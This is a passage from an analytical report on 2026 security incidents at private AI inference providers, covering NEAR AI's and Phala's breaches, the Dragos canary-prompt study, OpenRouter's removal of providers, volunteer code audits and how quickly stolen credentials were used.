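From the inference server, the attacker also reached an internal system behind an old chat feature and downloaded account details of about 100 users. The attacker also gained access to 18 customers' AI agents, including their chat histories and logs, on an older system that didn't use confidential computing. Stricter limits on the server's network connections might have prevented some of this, even with the same bugs in the serving software.

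NEAR AI paused its cloud service during the investigation, which protected users' requests but caused an outage for every customer. Before restoring access, it patched SGLang on all its inference servers and replaced the affected credentials. Withdrawing only the compromised server would not have been enough, because the attacker could have used the same bugs on any other server with the same software and settings.

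### Phala: a startup script that anyone could change

Phala rents out confidential virtual machines on which customers can run models or other software. On 31 May and 1 June 2026, an attacker changed about 100 of these machines without breaking their hardware protection. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of the attack.

Customers manage their machines through a web API. Some of its functions changed whichever machine matched a given ID, without checking who owned it. The attacker used one of these functions to replace a machine's pre-launch script, which runs with full administrator rights inside the virtual machine just before the customer's software starts. Saving the new script restarted the machine. The script then copied the customer's decrypted passwords and keys to the attacker's server, and the machine started up as usual.

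The attacker needed the machines' IDs, which Phala regards as private. Some came from a public listing that Phala has since removed, and Phala also names public attestation data as a source. Publishing attestation data lets outsiders check a service, but here it may also have helped the attacker find targets.

Phala states that the bug didn't affect the attestation chain, but the altered machines still received their secrets after restarting. Either nothing checked the script against an approved version before the secrets were released, or the attacker's change also updated the approved version. In NVIDIA's acceptance tests, a machine with changed launch settings should receive no key. The attack did not reach machines with Phala's "onchain" key management, in which a blockchain records the rules for releasing keys, because customers change those machines by a different route.

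A customer noticed the attack before Phala did. Phala's first public statement, *Security incident notice* (2026), says only that the company identified and patched the vulnerability. Five days later, the post-mortem credited the customer and said that Phala had logged every change but had not monitored the log in real time. Early notices can therefore be poor evidence of how a company detected an incident.

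| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 May, 22:26 | First confirmed change to a customer's machine |
| 1 June, 14:47 | A customer reports something odd |
| 1 June, 15:47 | Phala fixes the bug |
| 1 June, 15:53 | Phala has stopped all affected machines and undone the changes |

The incident lasted 1,047 minutes, and 981 of them (94%) passed before anyone at Phala knew about it. Automatic withdrawal after the customer's report could have shortened the incident by at most 66 minutes.

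Frequent attestation would not have protected the secrets either, because the script could copy them within moments of a restart. Even a check every minute would usually have come too late. To protect them, the key service would have had to reject the altered script before releasing them to the machine.

Phala has since added automated tests that reject any function without an ownership check. An AI coding assistant had helped write the faulty function, which passed ordinary tests. In June, Phala was still planning alerts for suspicious changes. It also plans to have a language model look for unusual patterns in the log, because the attacker had sent only three to five requests a minute to stay below simple rate limits.

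Undoing the changes stopped further copying, but the attacker still had what had already been copied. Phala therefore told affected customers to redeploy their machines from a clean start, which creates new keys, and to revoke every password and key the old machines had held.

### Two million prompts with fake secrets

The security company Dragos found other breaches without having access to the providers' servers. Between July and November 2026, its researchers sent nearly two million prompts to AI services, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. HD Moore, who led the study, and his colleagues hid unique web links in the prompts, along with fake login details, including working keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service, AWS.

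Security researchers call these planted secrets canaries. Each one existed in only one prompt, so any person or program that used it must have obtained text from that prompt. The links are too hard to guess. If each contains 20 random letters and digits, there are about 1.3 × 10³¹ possible combinations, and somebody who tried a billion of them would have about a 1 in 7 quadrillion chance of hitting any of the two million real links.

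A canary also identifies the model and service the researchers sent the prompt to and when they sent it, but not which company along the way leaked the text. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that the researchers mapped roughly 2,000 routes between services, and hundreds included a system they couldn't identify.

Cybernews groups the findings into three:

- At least three hosting providers had exposed data. In the worst case, intruders took a couple of hundred AWS keys, tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests.
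- Resellers on one marketplace could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools. They didn't have to break into anything.
- Several providers appeared to ignore customers' privacy settings or their own published policies. Some links came into use months after the researchers had sent them in a single request.

The earliest breach began in mid-July, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, and outsiders were still using some of the planted secrets in November. Under30CEO reports that all three hosting providers learned of their breaches from Dragos. The intruders almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because the providers processed them alongside the test prompts.

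Using a stolen key is stronger evidence of theft than opening a link, because security software may open links automatically. This became a point of dispute with MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer. The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says* reports that somebody or something in Singapore repeatedly opened links two to three days after the researchers had sent them to MiniMax's models. This happened only when the requests reached MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies ran the same models.

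MiniMax replied that its security system had collected links from messages and opened some of them to look for threats. That would explain a regular pattern from one place, but it fits less well with Moore's report that one link appeared weeks later in a workplace chat, where devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Even on MiniMax's account, the system stored links from customers who had asked for no storage. MiniMax said it had deleted the links and had found no evidence that conversations reached third parties.

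Canaries can prove that a leak happened, but they can also miss one, because an intruder might copy every prompt and never try the keys. If an intruder tries one in every 100 keys found, independently of the others, an operator has to send 300 canaries through the compromised server for a 95% chance of an alarm, which takes 30 hours at ten an hour. Unlike Dragos, an operator can record which server received each canary and so identify the machine to withdraw.

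### Phala: a server in developer bypass mode

Phala was one of the providers where the Dragos study found an exploit, according to Miller. Phala's private inference service runs entirely on TEE hardware. But the breached server was in a developer bypass mode, and the attacker got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which the TEE did not protect. Miller concludes that the TEE should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

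A key service or a user's software could have refused the server because of the bypass mode alone, if the attestation evidence showed it. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had earlier warned Phala that its live traffic was passing through software left in a development bypass mode.

Phala's product page for *Private Inference* advertises an attestation report and a signed receipt for every route. To be protected, a customer still needs software that checks the report before sending a prompt, because a receipt that arrives with the answer can reveal a problem only after the server has read the prompt.

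The server handled requests sent through an intermediary, OpenRouter, for one version of the DeepSeek V4 Flash model. According to ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*, Phala dated the breach to 21 and 22 October but said that it might have lasted until 8 November. OpenRouter had been sending Phala between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day, and Miller found no such traffic after 11 November. No report describes an attestation check that triggered this withdrawal.

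### OpenRouter's removals

OpenRouter gives customers a single connection to many AI models and passes their requests to the providers that run them. After the Dragos study, it removed three providers, as it announced on 22 November in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It also ended the "zero data retention" status of 125 endpoints. An endpoint is one provider's access point for one model, and zero data retention means that the provider doesn't routinely store prompts or answers after handling a request.

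The 125 endpoints included some that the researchers had flagged and others that OpenRouter removed as a precaution. They could apparently still serve customers who didn't require zero retention. Thijsman and colleagues suggested a similar intermediate step for Kubernetes nodes, which could lose access to sensitive work but stay in the cluster.

OpenRouter's announcement doesn't name the three removed providers, and press reports disagree:

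- ENTER.CO names Together AI, Phala and Novita. So does IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商*, which cites the technology site BleepingComputer.
- Miller writes that the three were "apparently" Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala.
- Network Security Magazine reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had named them, and *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) says that OpenRouter still hadn't by 1 December.

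Only Phala appears on both lists, and the end of its OpenRouter traffic supports its inclusion. The rest of the first list may come from confusing disclosure with removal. 杨 (2026) notes in *OpenRouter 下架三家服务商、撤销 125 个端点零数据留存资格* that Atlas Cloud, Novita, Phala and Together had all published statements about incidents, which doesn't mean that OpenRouter removed them.

Those statements describe several ways data can reach outsiders without anyone tampering with an inference server. According to ENTER.CO, an AI coding agent at Together exposed a login credential, and an outsider used it to download stored prompt samples from June and July. Novita misconfigured its routing, which sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax from 28 May to 11 November. Atlas Cloud deliberately forwarded requests to MiniMax's data centres in Singapore and stopped after the findings.

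Attestation of Together's inference servers would not have protected samples stored elsewhere. At Novita, a healthy server could have passed every check while the requests went to another company. Encryption from the user's device to an attested server would have kept that company from reading the misrouted requests, but the requests would then have failed instead of producing answers.

Losing Phala reduced OpenRouter's capacity only slightly. Miller estimates that all TEE providers together handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens OpenRouter processes each day. OpenRouter now requires endpoints to pass validation before they regain zero-retention status, and it is adapting Dragos's method to keep testing providers. This is a form of readmission check based on behaviour instead of signed measurements.

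### Volunteer audits

Attested services publish code and evidence so that outsiders can check them, but those outsiders are mostly volunteers. Miller, who has audited such services, knows of only one professional audit of the software behind NEAR AI's and Phala's systems, by the security company zkSecurity in 2025. He knows of no private inference provider that pays researchers a bug bounty for reporting flaws in this software.

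An auditor typically starts with the attestation evidence and looks for something the host could change without changing the evidence. Two cases show how hard it is to find every important flaw this way.

The company teemoon makes an Android app for NEAR AI and has reviewed every software image NEAR AI has released since July 2026. In August its reviewers noted that SGLang's control routes required no password. In September they added that only NEAR AI's proxy kept outside requests from reaching those routes. But they didn't find the bug in the proxy or realise that one of the routes could run code, and an attacker used both flaws in November. An operator with a rule against unprotected control routes could have blocked the release in August without knowing about either flaw.

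In the second case, the researcher KTibow examined the end-to-end encryption of Venice, a company that resells private inference. The user's software sends a public key with each request, and the protected server encrypts its answer with that key. Venice's format puts the key outside the encrypted part of the message, and Venice's server rewrites the field that holds it for every request. An insider at Venice, or anyone who broke into its servers, could therefore substitute their own key and read the answer.

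Attestation doesn't reveal this flaw, because the protected server is running exactly the code that Venice's customers expect. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller, had missed it. Public code made both discoveries possible, but the evidence gives little reason to assume that someone has already found a service's flaws just because its code is public.

### Comparing the incidents

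| Incident | What was wrong | What attestation covered | Who noticed | How long it lasted | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Wrong routing, faulty settings and a compiler bug | Would probably have passed | Users | 30 days until the routing fix, 44 until full deployment | Staff corrected the routing and rolled back changes |
| Phala, June 2026 | Altered startup scripts on about 100 machines | Hardware evidence intact, but secrets still reached altered machines | A customer | 17 hours | Staff stopped the machines |
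| Phala, autumn 2026 | Breached server in bypass mode | Could have shown the mode, if anyone had checked | Dragos, by Miller's account | 2 to 19 days | OpenRouter's traffic ended |
| NEAR AI, November 2026 | Attacker's code inside approved software | Would probably have passed | Not stated by The Block | Up to 3 days | NEAR AI paused the service and patched every server |
| Providers in the Dragos study, 2026 | Prompts copied at three or more hosts | Varied by provider | Dragos | Months, in the earliest case | OpenRouter removed three providers |

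No row describes an attestation failure that led to an automatic withdrawal. A stricter check could plausibly have helped in both Phala incidents, by withholding secrets from a machine with a new script in one and requests from a server in bypass mode in the other. The Anthropic and NEAR AI incidents needed other methods, such as comparing answers with those from a trusted copy of the model or watching for unexpected network connections.

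These incidents can't show how often attestation works, because companies seldom announce attacks that fail. Suppose attackers tamper with 1,000 servers and attestation stops 900 before they receive a key or a request. Staff reinstall those 900 and publish nothing, while the other 100 lead to incident reports. The reports would look the same if attackers had tampered with only 100 servers and attestation had stopped none.

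The same caution applies to comparing providers with and without TEEs. Miller points out that TEE providers are overrepresented among the three breached providers he lists, since they account for one of the three but only a tiny share of OpenRouter's traffic. But three is a very small sample. If one provider in ten used TEEs and breaches struck providers at random, there would be a 27% chance that at least one of three breached providers used them. Providers that publish their code and evidence may also have more of their faults reported.

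### How quickly attackers used what they took

Withdrawing a server doesn't cancel the credentials an attacker has already copied, and attackers often test these quickly. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that disclosed incidents between October and early November 2026. One was Fireworks AI, where an intruder used internal credentials to reach settings for customers' evaluation jobs. Fireworks found no sign that the intruder had accessed models or users' requests.

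Wiz traced two companies' keys after they were stolen from one of these platforms. In both cases, the attackers tested the key within 30 minutes. They used one heavily on the fourth day, sending about 800,000 requests to Amazon's AI service in 30 hours. The other turned up after seven days in what looked like a resale operation, which sent about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours. At list prices, the two cases together cost more than $100,000.

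A credential that expired after an hour could still have passed the attackers' first test but would have been useless days later. Many customers' keys don't expire, so somebody has to revoke them. When Wiz alerted Northflank, another affected platform, on 30 October, Northflank told its customers to assume that all their stored settings were compromised and to replace every credential in them.
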